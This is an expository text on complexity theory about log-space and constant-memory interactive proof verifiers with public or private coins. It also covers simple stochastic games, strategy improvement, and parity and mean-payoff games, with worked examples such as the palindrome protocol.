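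In the simple version that Condon presents, an alternating machine with memory s and time t gives a verifier with memory s log t. Fortnow and Lund's sharper version divides this by log s. For NC, s is log n and t is a power of log n, so log t and log s differ only by a constant factor and the verifier's memory is logarithmic. For P, s is also log n but t is polynomial in n, so the bound is (log n)²/log log n. Condon called it an intriguing open question whether logarithmic memory would be enough for P.

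*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a 2008 conference paper, proved that every problem in P has a public-coin interactive proof whose verifier uses O(log n) memory and polynomial time. The verifier always accepts a true claim from an honest prover and accepts a false one with probability at most 1/2, whatever the prover does. Ten repetitions reduce that probability to less than one in a thousand. The honest prover also runs in polynomial time. Condon's linear program shows that public-coin log-space verifiers cannot decide problems outside P, so those that must finish in polynomial time decide exactly the problems in P.

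The proof goes through a circuit for the problem layer by layer, from the output to the input. Goldwasser and colleagues encode the values of all the gates in a layer as one low-degree polynomial. The prover starts with a claim about the output. In each phase, the verifier uses random challenges to turn a claim about one point of a layer's polynomial into a claim about one point of the next layer's polynomial, then forgets the earlier claim. At the input layer, it checks the last claim by computing the value from the input.

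Its memory stays small for two reasons. First, Goldwasser and colleagues label each gate with a few symbols from a large alphabet instead of many single bits, and let each coordinate range over a set whose size is a fixed power of the alphabet's size. A random point then takes only a constant factor more memory than a gate's label.

The second concerns the circuit's wiring, which the verifier has no room to store. The verifier's checks need values that depend on which gates feed which, and the prover supplies them. A log-space machine can generate the whole circuit, so the prover's statements about the wiring are statements about a log-space computation. Goldwasser and colleagues check these statements with a separate proof for such computations, in which the verifier can work out the wiring by itself.

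In their general theorem, for a circuit of size S and depth d on n input bits, the verifier's time is n multiplied by a polynomial in d and log S, and its memory is O(log S). For problems in NC, this time is only slightly more than it takes to read the input. For other problems in P, the depth can be polynomial in n, and the verifier's time can then be a larger polynomial.

The earlier protocols, including Fortnow and Lund's, required the honest prover to work for more than polynomial time even when the problem was easy. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted to avoid this so that a weak device could hand a computation to a server it does not trust and check the answer with much less work than the computation takes. The server needs only polynomial time to prove a correct result, and a cheating server cannot get round the check even with unlimited computing power.

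Cook (2022), in *More Verifier Efficient Interactive Protocols for Bounded Space*, reduced the verifier's time for computations that use little memory. If a computation takes T steps and S cells of memory on an input of length n, his verifier needs S log T + n steps, up to smaller logarithmic factors. For a trillion steps and 1,000 cells, S log T is about 40,000.

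## Two players and chance: simple stochastic games

A log-space referee can also flip public coins while a prover and a refuter argue. Condon showed in *The Complexity of Stochastic Games* (1992) that every such game can be reduced to a game of moving a marker on a graph, which she called a simple stochastic game.

Every dot, or vertex, of the graph has two arrows out, except for the two that end the game, called the 1-sink and the 0-sink. At a max vertex the prover chooses which arrow the marker follows, at a min vertex the refuter chooses, and at an average vertex a fair coin decides. The prover wins if the marker reaches the 1-sink, and the refuter wins if it reaches the 0-sink or moves forever. The value of a vertex is the prover's chance of winning from there when both players play as well as they can. The decision problem is whether the value of the starting vertex is greater than one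 half.

### A game with six vertices

| Vertex | Who chooses | Arrows lead to | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | prover | C or D | 2/3 |
| B | refuter | C or D | 1/3 |
| C | coin | 1-sink or B | 2/3 |
| D | coin | A or 0-sink | 1/3 |
| 1-sink | game over | none | 1 |
| 0-sink | game over | none | 0 |

The coin at C leads straight to the 1-sink half the time, so C is worth at least 1/2. The coin at D leads straight to the 0-sink half the time, so D is worth at most 1/2. The prover therefore moves from A to C, and the refuter moves from B to D. If c and d are the values of C and D, then c = ½(1 + d) and d = ½c, so c = 2/3 and d = 1/3. The prover wins from A with probability 2/3, so the answer is yes.

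If the prover controlled B as well, it could keep sending the marker back to C until the coin led to the 1-sink, and A would be worth 1.

### The referee behind the game

The vertices represent the referee's configurations. The prover writes the next symbol at a max vertex, the refuter writes it at a min vertex, and the referee flips a coin at an average vertex. The sinks are acceptance and rejection. Since a log-space referee has only polynomially many configurations, a polynomial-time machine can write out the graph. Conversely, a log-space referee can run any simple stochastic game, because it needs to remember only the marker's position.

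Condon proved in 1992 that the decision problem is complete for log-space referees with public coins, two competing players and unbounded error. This means that such a referee can decide the problem, and that any problem such a referee can decide can be reduced to it.

The theorem needs unbounded error because a game's value can be very close to ½. Suppose a coin flip at the start leads either to the 1-sink or to 99 more flips, which must all come up heads for the prover to win. The value is then ½ + 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A referee that plays this game once is barely more likely to accept than to reject, and it cannot count enough repetitions to get a reliable majority vote.

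Every problem that a bounded-error referee decides still translates into a simple stochastic game, but the referee can no longer decide an arbitrary simple stochastic game by having the players play it. Condon's argument therefore gives only an upper bound on what such a referee can decide. The referee can decide at least every problem in P, since it can ignore its coins.

If the referee has a strict polynomial time limit, a polynomial-time algorithm can list every pair of a configuration and a step number and compute the values backwards from the last step. The referee then decides exactly P under either kind of error, so any extra power would have to come from games that can run much longer.

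### Fixed strategies and short certificates

Neither player gains anything by remembering how the marker reached its current vertex. Suppose the prover always follows the arrow to the vertex with the higher value. The prover's moves then leave the value of the marker's position unchanged, coin flips leave it unchanged on average, and the refuter's moves never lower it. If the game is sure to end, the marker finishes at a sink worth 0 or 1, so it reaches the 1-sink with probability at least the value of the starting vertex. The same argument works for the refuter.

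To handle games that may go on forever, Condon adds a tiny chance of rejection after each move, as in her proof for one player. In a game with n vertices, every value is a fraction with a denominator of at most 4ⁿ, so any value above one half exceeds it by at least 1/(2 × 4ⁿ). A small enough chance of rejection therefore cannot change whether the value is above one half.

A fixed strategy is short enough to serve as a certificate. To prove a yes answer, the prover lists one arrow for each max vertex. Fixing those arrows leaves a game between the refuter and the coin, which the checker solves with the linear program for one-player games. A list of the refuter's arrows proves a no answer in the same way. The decision problem is therefore in both NP and coNP, the class of problems whose no answers have short certificates. If it were NP-complete, NP and coNP would be equal, which few theorists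 expect.

Several strategies may prove the same yes answer, but once the game is sure to end, the equations that relate each vertex's value to those of its neighbours have only one solution. A checker can therefore use the list of all the values as the certificate, and it will accept exactly one list. This puts the decision problem in both UP, the class of problems in which every yes input has exactly one valid certificate, and coUP, which is defined the same way for no inputs.

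### Why the linear program fails with two players

In the one-player program, minimising the sum pushes the value of each prover vertex down to the larger of its two neighbours' values. The value of a refuter vertex must instead be at most each of its neighbours' values, and something must push it up to the smaller of the two.

For the six-vertex game, with a and b for the values of A and B, the conditions are

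a ≥ c, a ≥ d, b ≤ c, b ≤ d, c = ½(1 + b), d = ½a.

Minimising a + b + c + d makes b equal to 0 and therefore a equal to 1/2, which leads to the wrong answer, "no". Maximising the sum makes a equal to 1. The true value of a is 2/3.

One linear objective that works is (a − c) + (d − b), which is never negative under these conditions and is 0 only at the true values. But writing it down requires already knowing that the prover should go to C and the refuter to D. The expression (a − c)(a − d) + (c − b)(d − b) doesn't require this knowledge, since it is 0 whenever each player's value equals that of one of its neighbours, but it is not linear.

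### Strategy improvement

Strategy improvement replaces the two-player game with a series of one-player games:

1. Choose one arrow at every max vertex.
2. Keep those arrows fixed and compute the refuter's best reply with the one-player linear program. This gives every vertex a provisional value.
3. Look for a max vertex whose unused arrow leads to a higher value than the arrow in use, and switch it.
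4. Repeat from step 2 until no switch helps.

In the six-vertex game, suppose the prover starts by choosing the arrow from A to D. The marker then goes back and forth between A and D until it reaches the 0-sink, so A and D are worth 0. C is worth 1/2, so the prover switches to C. The refuter's best reply is to move from B to D, which makes A and C worth 2/3 and D worth 1/3. No switch helps now, so these values are correct.

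In a game that is sure to end, each switch raises the value of at least one vertex and lowers none, so no strategy repeats. When no switch helps, the provisional values satisfy all the equations, so they are the true values. But a game with 100 max vertices has 2¹⁰⁰ strategies, and with a bad rule for choosing switches, the method might go through a huge number of them.

While the current strategy is not optimal, at least one improving switch is to an arrow of an optimal strategy. Making only such switches reaches the optimum after at most one switch per max vertex, but it is difficult to tell them from the other improving switches.

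This distinguishes games from linear programs in general. The simplex method for linear programs also improves a solution step by step, moving between corners of a many-sided solid. In November 2026 OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture by showing that some of these solids have corners that are more than polynomially many edges apart. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this rules out a polynomial-time simplex method that visits only exact corners. It does not rule out a fast form of strategy improvement.

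*Strategy Improvement, the Simplex Algorithm and Lopsidedness* (2025) reports that researchers used a link between strategy improvement and the simplex method to show that several natural rules for choosing the next step (random-edge, random-facet, Zadeh and Cunningham) are not polynomial for the simplex method. *Lower bounds for ranking-based pivot rules* (Disser, Loho and colleagues, 2025) still lists finding a polynomial rule for strategy improvement as a prominent open problem.

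### Choosing switches at random

In 1995 Walter Ludwig gave a randomised version that needs only e^O(√n) expected time when each of the n max vertices has two arrows. As Zwick (2026) describes it in *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm*, the algorithm starts with any strategy, deletes a random arrow that the strategy does not use, and solves the smaller game by the same method. It then puts the arrow back. If switching to that arrow would not help, the solution of the smaller game is optimal for the whole game. Otherwise, the algorithm makes the switch and starts again on the whole game from the improved strategy.

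Random choice helps because one switch can settle many vertices. The unused arrows can be ranked by how well the prover could do without each one. After switching to the deleted arrow, the prover does better than it ever could without that arrow, and so better than it could without any one of the arrows ranked below it. All later strategies must therefore use the deleted arrow and every arrow ranked below it. Because the algorithm picked the deleted arrow at random, a successful switch settles about half of the vertices on average.

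If each vertex has two arrows, the expected number of switches is at most e^(2√n), where n is the number of max vertices. For n = 100, this bound is about 485 million, compared with about 10³⁰ strategies.

Björklund and Vorobyov extended the method to games with more than two arrows per vertex. For m arrows in total, the earlier analysis gave a bound of e^O(√(n ln(m/√n))). Zwick's analysis of July 2026 lowers it to e^O(√(n ln(m/n))). If every vertex has at most ten arrows, for example, the bound drops from e^O(√(n ln n)) to e^O(√n). The bound improves because the new analysis, unlike the earlier one, uses the fact that each arrow belongs to one vertex and a strategy uses exactly one arrow from each vertex. Once the algorithm has ruled out all but one of a vertex's arrows, that vertex can be removed from the problem. Hansen and Zwick reached the same bound in 2015 with a much more complicated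 algorithm.

### Parity games, payoff games and semidefinite programs

Many games without coins, such as parity games, translate into simple stochastic games. In a parity game, every vertex has a whole number and the marker moves forever. The prover wins if the largest number that appears infinitely often is even. Software engineers use these games to check whether a program meets its specification. In *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time*, Calude, Jain and colleagues solved them in time n^(log m + 6), where n is the number of vertices and m the number of different values.

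In a mean-payoff game, each move earns the prover a reward, which may be negative, and the prover tries to keep the long-run average at or above a threshold. A parity game with n vertices becomes a mean-payoff game with threshold 0 if each vertex carrying the number p gives a reward of (−n)^p. In any loop without repeated vertices, the reward for the largest number then outweighs the rewards for all smaller numbers combined. The rewards can be very large, about 10¹⁸ for n = 1,000 and p = 6.

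Zwick and Paterson's *The complexity of mean payoff games on graphs* reduces mean-payoff games to simple stochastic games. The reduction scales the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and stops the game after each move with a tiny probability. When the game stops, the marker moves to the 1-sink with probability equal to the latest reward. The prover's chance of winning is then close to its long-run average reward. The paper also gives an algorithm for mean-payoff games that is fast when the rewards are small, but it does not help with the large rewards that come from parity games.

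If mean-payoff games also include coin flips, there are reductions in both directions. Gurvich and Miltersen (2008) proved that solving these stochastic mean-payoff games is polynomial-time equivalent to solving simple stochastic games.

A log-space referee with two players can decide parity games even with bounded error, although nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm for them before 2026. After each move, the referee flips coins and stops with a small probability, ruling for the prover if the current vertex carries an even number and for the refuter if it carries an odd one. For 1,000 vertices, it could stop with probability 2⁻¹⁴ at the largest number, and with a probability 2¹⁴ times smaller at each next lower number. If the prover follows a winning strategy, the largest number in every loop is even, and the referee is far more likely to stop there than at all the loop's odd numbers combined.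 The prover then wins with probability above 7/8. The expected time grows exponentially with how many different numbers the vertices carry.

Benerecetti, Dell'Erba and Mogavero (2024) note that Jurdziński's reductions from parity games to simple stochastic games are unambiguous, meaning that they preserve the uniqueness of certificates. The reductions therefore place parity games in UP and coUP as well.

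Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra, in *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Programming*, translated all of these games into semidefinite programs. These are linear programs that may also contain conditions such as u² ≤ vw for non-negative v and w. The translation replaces each value x with t^x for a very large t. If u, v and w stand for t^x, t^y and t^z, the condition that x is at most the average of y and z becomes u² ≤ vw. The condition that x is at most the larger of y and z becomes, very nearly, u ≤ v + w, because the larger term dominates the sum. The result showed that deciding exactly whether a semidefinite program has a solution, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm, is at least as hard as solving the games.

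### A polynomial-time algorithm in November 2026

In July 2026, Zwick still called it a major open problem whether these games have a polynomial-time algorithm. That October, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a collection of new mathematical manuscripts, listed quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games in its theoretical computer science selection. A quasipolynomial running time is one such as n^(log n), which for 10,000 vertices is about 10⁵³, compared with about 10⁸⁷ for e^(2√n).

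On 28 November, Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reported a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the optimal strategy in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, where the players move in turn and see everything. Simple stochastic games are of this kind. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) credits Andersson and Miltersen with proving that the whole family is no harder than Condon's games. The algorithm therefore also solves parity and mean-payoff games in polynomial time. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, a paper from the same month, still describe the problem as open.

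The new algorithm implies that log-space referees with public coins and two players who see everything decide exactly the problems in P, under bounded or unbounded error. Condon's theorem had shown only that the unbounded-error class lies between P and NP ∩ coNP.

Games in which both players choose simultaneously are harder to analyse. Players may need to randomise, and a nearly optimal strategy can require probabilities as small as 1 divided by 2^(2^n), which has too many digits to write out in full. Asadi and Chatterjee proved that approximating the value of such a game is in TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution that a polynomial-time machine can check. Deciding whether the value reaches a given threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether a short sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications produces a positive number, when the result can have exponentially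 many digits.

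## Referees with private coins: what hiding the coin flips adds

When the players see every coin flip, a log-space referee decides exactly the problems in P, with either one player or two. If it hides its flips, it can decide every problem in EXP with a single player. Some of those problems lie outside P by the time hierarchy theorem, so hiding the flips provably makes a log-space referee more powerful.

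### Checking a palindrome with a hidden coin

A palindrome is a string that reads the same in both directions, such as abba. A verifier with constant memory cannot recognise palindromes by itself, even if it flips coins. With a prover's help it can, as Dwork and Stockmeyer showed in *Finite state verifiers I* (1992). The verifier and the prover repeat this round:

1. The verifier secretly flips a coin. On heads it moves its reading head to the left end of the input, and on tails to the right end.
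2. The prover sends the whole input from left to right, one letter at a time.
3. The verifier compares each letter with the one under its reading head and then moves the head one place towards the far end. If a letter differs, or the prover sends too few letters or too many, the verifier rejects.

The verifier accepts after, say, ten rounds without an error. A palindrome reads the same in both directions, so an honest prover passes every time.

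The string abaa is not a palindrome, because it reads aaba backwards. A prover who claims that it is one must choose what to send without knowing the coin:

| The prover sends | Heads: the verifier expects abaa | Tails: the verifier expects aaba |
|---|---|---|
| abaa | passes | fails at the second letter |
| aaba | fails at the second letter | passes |
| anything else | fails | fails |

No string passes in both cases, so the verifier catches the prover in each round with probability at least 1/2. The prover survives k rounds with probability at most 1/2^k, or 1/1,024 for ten rounds. The verifier must remember the coin flip and the round number, and neither grows with the input. For an input of a million letters, ten rounds take at most about 20 million steps, including the trips back to the end where each round starts.

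If the coin were public, the prover would send abaa after heads and aaba after tails and would never fail.

### Why public coins cannot do it

Dwork and Stockmeyer also proved that a constant-memory verifier with public coins cannot recognise palindromes, whatever protocol it uses and however long it runs. Condon outlines their proof by contradiction.

Suppose a public-coin verifier with ten states gives the right verdict on every string with probability above 3/4. Take an input that consists of a string w of m letters followed by w reversed. The verifier's reading head may cross the middle many times. Each time it enters or leaves the left half, it is in one of ten states and at one of two ends. There are therefore 20 ways in and 20 ways out, so 400 probabilities describe the left half's entire effect on the verifier. The prover's replies affect these probabilities, but a prover who sees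 all the coins loses nothing by basing each reply only on the verifier's current configuration. With such a prover, the 400 probabilities are the same on every visit.

Two strings are close if their zero probabilities are in the same places and the others differ by a factor of at most 1.008. Among long enough strings, two different ones must be close. For some constant c, every nonzero probability is at least 1/c^m, where m is the length of the strings. If c = 1,000 and m = 10,000, the range from 1/c^m to 1 divides into about 8.7 million intervals, each spanning a factor of 1.008. Once the places of the zeros are fixed, the 400 probabilities can fall into these intervals in fewer than 2⁹²²⁰ ways. At least 2⁹⁶⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings have their zeros in the same places, so two of them, w and v, must have all their nonzero probabilities in the same intervals and are therefore close.

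If the input is v followed by w reversed, and is not a palindrome, a cheating prover can answer as an honest prover would on two different inputs. It answers as if the input were v followed by v reversed while the verifier's head is in the left half, and as if it were w followed by w reversed while the head is in the right half. The prover can do this because it sees the public coins and so always knows where the head is.

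The verifier's crossings of the middle form a Markov chain, a system that jumps between states with fixed probabilities. Its 23 states are the verifier's ten states on each side of the middle, plus start, accept and reject. The chains for the spliced input and for the palindrome built from w differ only in the left half, where each probability differs by a factor of at most 1.008. By a theorem of Leighton and Rivest, the two acceptance probabilities then differ by a factor of at most 1.008 to the power 46, about 1.44. The verifier accepts the palindrome with probability above 3/4, so it accepts the spliced input with probability above 0.51. It should accept the spliced input with probability below 1/4, so no such verifier exists.

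The splice fails when the coins are hidden, because the prover cannot tell which half the head is in, so it does not know when to switch. When the coins are public, the splicing argument also rules out other problems in which two distant parts of the input must match, such as recognising a string followed by a marker and a copy of that string.

### A log-space verifier for every problem in EXP

A verifier that hides its coin flips can also check a text far too long for it to store. Condon and, independently, Dwork and Stockmeyer used this to show that a log-space verifier with private coins can decide every problem in EXP.

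By the theorem of Chandra and colleagues, every problem in EXP is a question about an alternating machine with polynomial memory. A configuration of such a machine is a string of polynomial length, say 1,024 symbols. A log-space verifier has room for a position in that string, which takes 10 bits, but not for the string itself. So the prover recites a run of the machine, one full configuration after another:

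1. At an existential configuration, the prover chooses the next step. At a universal one, the verifier flips a coin and tells the prover the result, and the coin decides the step.
2. For each configuration, the verifier also picks a position at random, keeps it secret, and remembers the few symbols around it. When the next configuration arrives, the verifier checks the symbol at that position against the machine's rules.
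3. If the verifier finds an error, or the run ends in a rejecting configuration, it rejects.
4. The verifier flips another 20 coins for each configuration. If every one of these coins in the whole run comes up heads, it accepts at the end of the run. Otherwise the prover starts again from the beginning.

The prover has to see the coins for universal configurations so that it can respond to them. The positions of the symbols the verifier checks must stay secret, because a prover who knew which one it would check could falsify one of the other 1,023.

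If the claim is true, the prover can win every run without breaking a rule, so the verifier never rejects and eventually accepts.

Let T be the number of configurations in a full run, and suppose the claim is false. If the prover follows the rules, random choices defeat it with probability at least 1/2^T, as in the circuit debate with coins. To avoid defeat, the prover has to break a rule, and the verifier notices a broken rule with probability at least 1/1,024. So the verifier rejects in any given run with probability at least 1/2^(T + 10). The chance that all 20T stopping coins come up heads is 1/2^(20T), which is far smaller.

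Breaking a rule early to jump to an accepting configuration does not help the prover, even though a shorter run has fewer stopping coins. Even a run of two configurations needs 40 heads, which has a chance of about one in a trillion, while the verifier notices the jump about one time in a thousand. Reciting forever does not help either if the machine keeps its own step counter. Every legal run then ends, so an endless recitation contains infinitely many errors, and the verifier eventually finds one.

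The drawback is the running time. When the claim is true, the verifier goes through about 2^(20T) runs on average before the stopping coins all come up heads, and T can be exponential in the length of the input. If T is 2^n, an input of 20 symbols gives runs of about a million configurations, and the expected number of runs has more than six million digits. Such running times, like 2^(2^n), are called doubly exponential. The verifier does not count the runs, and it needs only one bit to record whether a stopping coin has come up tails in the current run.

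A verifier with constant memory can do nearly as well. It has no room to store a position, so it uses the input to measure distance. After picking a symbol, it moves its reading head one place along the input for each further symbol the prover sends, and it uses the length of the input to determine when the matching symbol of the next configuration is due. This works if the configurations are about as long as the input, and it covers every problem solvable in time 2^O(n). The verifier can no longer pick positions with equal probability. It flips a coin at each symbol and picks the first one that gets heads, so it picks the 30th symbol only about once in a billion times, and the stopping event has to be rarer still.

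Condon's general theorem is that if s is at least linear in n, a private-coin verifier with memory proportional to log s can decide every problem that a public-coin verifier can decide with memory s. On an input of 1,000 symbols, a public-coin verifier that uses n² cells needs a million of them. The private-coin verifier needs only a few 20-bit pointers, because the prover recites the contents of the million cells and the verifier only has to keep track of a position among them. With private coins, the prover knows the messages it has received but not the verifier's configuration, so it has only partial information about the game.

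### The Condon–Lipton bound

Hiding the coins also makes these verifiers harder to analyse. If the prover can see the coins, it always knows the current configuration, and a linear program can compute its best replies. Otherwise it knows only the probability of each configuration, and there are infinitely many possible probability distributions.

Condon and Lipton (1989), in *On the Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proofs*, gave the first substantial upper bound on what such verifiers can decide. They showed that a log-space verifier that rejects false claims with high probability must do so within doubly exponential time, whatever the prover does.

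The proof is simplest when the verifier sends no messages, so that the prover's whole strategy is one endless string of a's and b's. Suppose also that the verifier always halts. Let m be the number of configurations in which it waits for a symbol. After each symbol, there is a list of configurations that the verifier might be in, and only 2^m such lists are possible. If the verifier could not halt during the next 2^m symbols, some list would appear twice. The prover could then repeat the symbols between the two appearances forever, and the verifier would never halt, which contradicts the assumption.

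So at every point the verifier has some chance of halting within the next 2^m symbols. Every possible transition has probability at least about 1/2^m, so that chance is at least 1/2^(m × 2^m). For m = 10 this is 1/2¹⁰²⁴⁰. For a log-space verifier m is polynomial in n, which gives the doubly exponential time. If the verifier does send messages, Condon and Lipton replace the string with a tree that branches on each possible message, and the same argument works.

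If an ordinary Markov chain with m states can halt, its expected halting time is exponential in m. The extra exponential arises because the prover can change the transition probabilities at every step.

Condon and Lipton also showed that the bound on time cannot be improved by much. In their example, a constant-memory verifier has the prover count in binary from 1 to 2^n repeatedly, and flips one coin for each number. It halts when every flip in a count comes up heads. The verifier cannot count to 2^n itself, but it can check the prover's counting by secretly picking digits and using the input's length to find the same digit in the next number. With an input of ten letters, each count has 1,024 numbers, and the verifier halts after about 2¹⁰²⁴ counts.

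Since the game effectively ends within doubly exponential time, an alternating machine can simulate it in that time. Alternating time corresponds to memory, so every problem that a private-coin log-space verifier decides is solvable with doubly exponential memory. The power of these verifiers therefore lies between exponential time and doubly exponential memory. Condon and Lipton described the corresponding gap for constant-memory verifiers as large, and nobody seems to have closed either gap since.

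Condon suggested looking at the role of repetition. Every known protocol repeats an exponentially long run a doubly exponential number of times. A protocol without this repetition might decide problems beyond EXP, while a proof that repetition is always enough would lower the upper bound.

### Verifiers that may run forever, and verifiers with two provers

The upper bound holds only because the verifier has to stop on false claims. Under the weak definition, which lets it run forever on them, Condon and Lipton's constant-memory verifier works for every recursively enumerable problem. The prover recites the computation of a two-counter machine, which can simulate any computer program. The prover writes each counter's value as a row of identical letters, and the verifier has to check that successive rows have the right lengths, although it cannot count the letters.

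The verifier compares a row of i letters with a row of j letters using a variant of Freivalds's test for equal blocks. It first checks that i and j leave the same remainder on division by 10, then holds repeated contests between two sets of coin flips. In each contest, one side, "double", wins if 2i coins or 2j coins all come up heads. The other side, "sum", gets two tries at i + j heads in a row. If i = j, the sides are equally likely to win. If i is 10 and j is 20, double wins with probability about 2⁻²⁰ and sum with probability about 2⁻²⁹, so double is roughly 500 times as likely to win. The verifier rejects if double wins many contests before sum wins any.

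If the prover's claim is false, there is no finished accepting computation to recite. If the prover invents one, the verifier rejects with high probability. If it recites a computation that never finishes, the verifier runs forever. Hidden coins are essential here too. *Turing-equivalent automata using a fixed-size quantum memory* (2012) notes that public-coin protocols cannot reach this power under any given memory bound.

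The same construction settled a question from the late 1960s about machines that have no prover. Condon and Lipton wrote the prover's recitation on the input tape of a probabilistic machine that has constant memory and reads its input once. The machine accepts some input with high probability exactly when the recited program halts, so no algorithm can decide for every machine of this kind whether such an input exists.

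A verifier can use two provers as memory if they cannot talk to each other. To store a bit, it gives one prover a random bit and the other prover the same bit, flipped if the stored bit is 1. Neither prover learns the stored bit, but the verifier can recover it by comparing their answers. Feige and Shamir, and independently Condon and Lipton, showed that two provers let a constant-memory verifier decide every problem that any algorithm can decide, even if the verifier reads its input only once and must halt. Adding a third prover does not let it decide more problems.

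### Private coins and a polynomial time limit

With one prover, private coins, logarithmic memory and a polynomial time limit, a verifier decides exactly the problems in PSPACE.

A log-space verifier with private coins that runs in polynomial time can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. It cannot decide more because no polynomial-time verifier can, however much memory it uses. Condon and, independently, Rompel showed that it can decide every problem in PSPACE by starting from a polynomial-time verifier with ample memory, such as the one in the sum-check protocol. The prover sends that larger verifier's configurations, including its record of the conversation so far. The log-space verifier flips the coins that the larger one would flip, announces them, and checks one secretly chosen symbol of each configuration.

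Suppose that configurations have 1,024 symbols and that the larger verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3. When the claim is false, the probability that a run's recitation ends in rejection or contains an error is at least 2/3. The log-space verifier detects an error with probability at least 1/1,024, so it rejects a false claim with probability at least 1/1,536 per run. A prover with a false claim passes 10,000 runs with probability below 0.2%, while an honest prover passes them all because the sum-check verifier always accepts a true claim. The log-space verifier can count to 10,000 with 14 bits, so it needs no stopping coins.

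Public coins under the same limits give exactly P, as Goldwasser and colleagues proved. Nobody has proved that hidden coins help a log-space verifier with a polynomial time limit, because that would require proving that P differs from PSPACE. Hidden coins provably help a constant-memory verifier, because the palindrome protocol runs in polynomial time and constant-memory verifiers with public coins can't decide palindromes even without a time limit. Constant-memory verifiers with private coins and polynomial time can also decide at least one NP-complete problem.

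The log-space verifier gets much of its power from sending messages to the prover. If it can only receive them, polynomial time and private coins give exactly NP. The prover's strategy is then a fixed text, and each letter of the text corresponds to a matrix of transition probabilities between the verifier's configurations. The probability of acceptance is an entry in the product of those matrices, so a polynomial-time machine can check a proposed text by multiplying them. Condon used this connection to study the problem of choosing a sequence of k matrices from a set, given the set and k and with repetition allowed, to maximize a particular entry of the product. She showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the maximum within any constant factor unless P = NP. This was the first use of interactive proofs to show that an NP-complete problem is hard to approximate.

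The number of hidden coins also matters. *Space-bounded quantum interactive proof systems* (2024) recounts that a log-space verifier limited to logarithmically many coin flips can verify exactly the languages in NP, even if it can send messages to the prover.

| Limit on a verifier with one prover | Public coins | Private coins |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic memory | P | at least EXP, at most doubly exponential memory |
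| Logarithmic memory and polynomial time | P | PSPACE |
| Polynomial time | PSPACE | PSPACE |

### Why secrecy adds nothing when only time is limited

A polynomial-time verifier that can store the conversation gains no power from hiding its coins. Goldwasser and Sipser (1986) showed this in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* by converting any private-coin proof into a public-coin one, several years before anyone knew that the languages with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE.

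In the simplest case, the private-coin verifier flips 100 secret coins, computes a question from them, and accepts or rejects the prover's answer. Suppose that there are 2⁶⁰ possible questions and that each arises from 2⁴⁰ coin sequences. If the claim is true, the prover has a winning answer to every question. If it is false, even the best answers win for at most 2⁸⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ coin sequences, or about one in a million. The public-coin version asks the prover to show that the set of winning sequences is large:

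1. The verifier announces a random hash function, which scrambles each question into 55 bits, and a random 55-bit target. The prover must name a question that hashes to the target and give its answer.
2. The verifier announces another random hash function, which scrambles each coin sequence into 35 bits, and a random 35-bit target. The prover must name a coin sequence that hashes to this target and leads to the question it named.
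3. The verifier runs the old verifier on that coin sequence and that answer, and accepts if the old verifier does.

If the claim is true, then on average 32 questions hit the 55-bit target and 32 coin sequences for the chosen question hit the 35-bit target. The prover can pass both tests with probability at least 15/16. If the claim is false, each of the 2⁸⁰ winning sequences passes both tests with probability 2⁻⁹⁰, so the prover succeeds with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand.

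The prover sees every coin in this version, but it must commit to an answer before the 35-bit target selects a coin sequence, so the answer cannot depend on that sequence. Hiding the coins ensured this in the original protocol. The conversion is longer for proofs with many rounds and questions that are not equally likely, but it uses the same method. *EQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (2026) describes it as random hashing plus a check in which the new verifier simulates the old one on the transcript and the private coins that the prover claims.

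That check needs memory because the verifier must hold the question, the answer, the hash function and the claimed coins, and must be sure that the prover's answers match those the prover gave earlier. In the example, a simple hash function from 100 bits to 35 takes 3,500 random bits to describe. A polynomial-time verifier can store all this, but a log-space verifier cannot. The log-space verifier could ask the prover to recite the check, but it needs hidden coins to trust the recitation.

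For log-space verifiers without a time limit, no conversion from private to public coins can keep the space limit, because it would put EXP inside P. If the verifiers also have a polynomial time limit, a conversion that kept both limits would prove that P equals PSPACE.

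## Referees with few random bits

The log-space verifiers that decide every problem in EXP flip new hidden coins for every configuration the prover recites. A verifier with only a few hidden coins decides much less. The table shows what such a verifier can decide with one prover and no public coins.

| Hidden coin flips | Constant memory | Logarithmic memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | regular languages | NL |
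| A fixed number | NL | NL |
| Logarithmically many | at least NL, at most NP | NP |
| Polynomially many, in polynomial time | some NP-complete problems, at most PSPACE | PSPACE |

### Logarithmically many hidden coins

If a verifier flips 3 log₂ n coins, there are n³ possible outcomes, or a million for an input of 100 symbols. A certificate of polynomial length can therefore list the prover's reply in every possible conversation. A polynomial-time machine can use these replies to run the verifier on every outcome and count how often the verifier accepts, so the verifier can decide only problems in NP.

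To show that such a verifier can decide everything in NP, Condon and Ladner used Richard Lipton's test for comparing two multisets, which are lists where repetitions count but order does not. The verifier fixes a prime p and secretly picks a random number r below p. For each number a in a list, it multiplies a running total by r − a and keeps the remainder on division by p. The final total is the list's fingerprint.

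With p = 101 and r = 10, the lists 2, 3, 3, 7 and 3, 7, 2, 3 both give 8 × 7 × 7 × 3 = 1,176, which leaves remainder 65 modulo p. The list 2, 3, 7, 7 gives 8 × 7 × 3 × 3 = 504, which leaves remainder 100, so its multiset is different.

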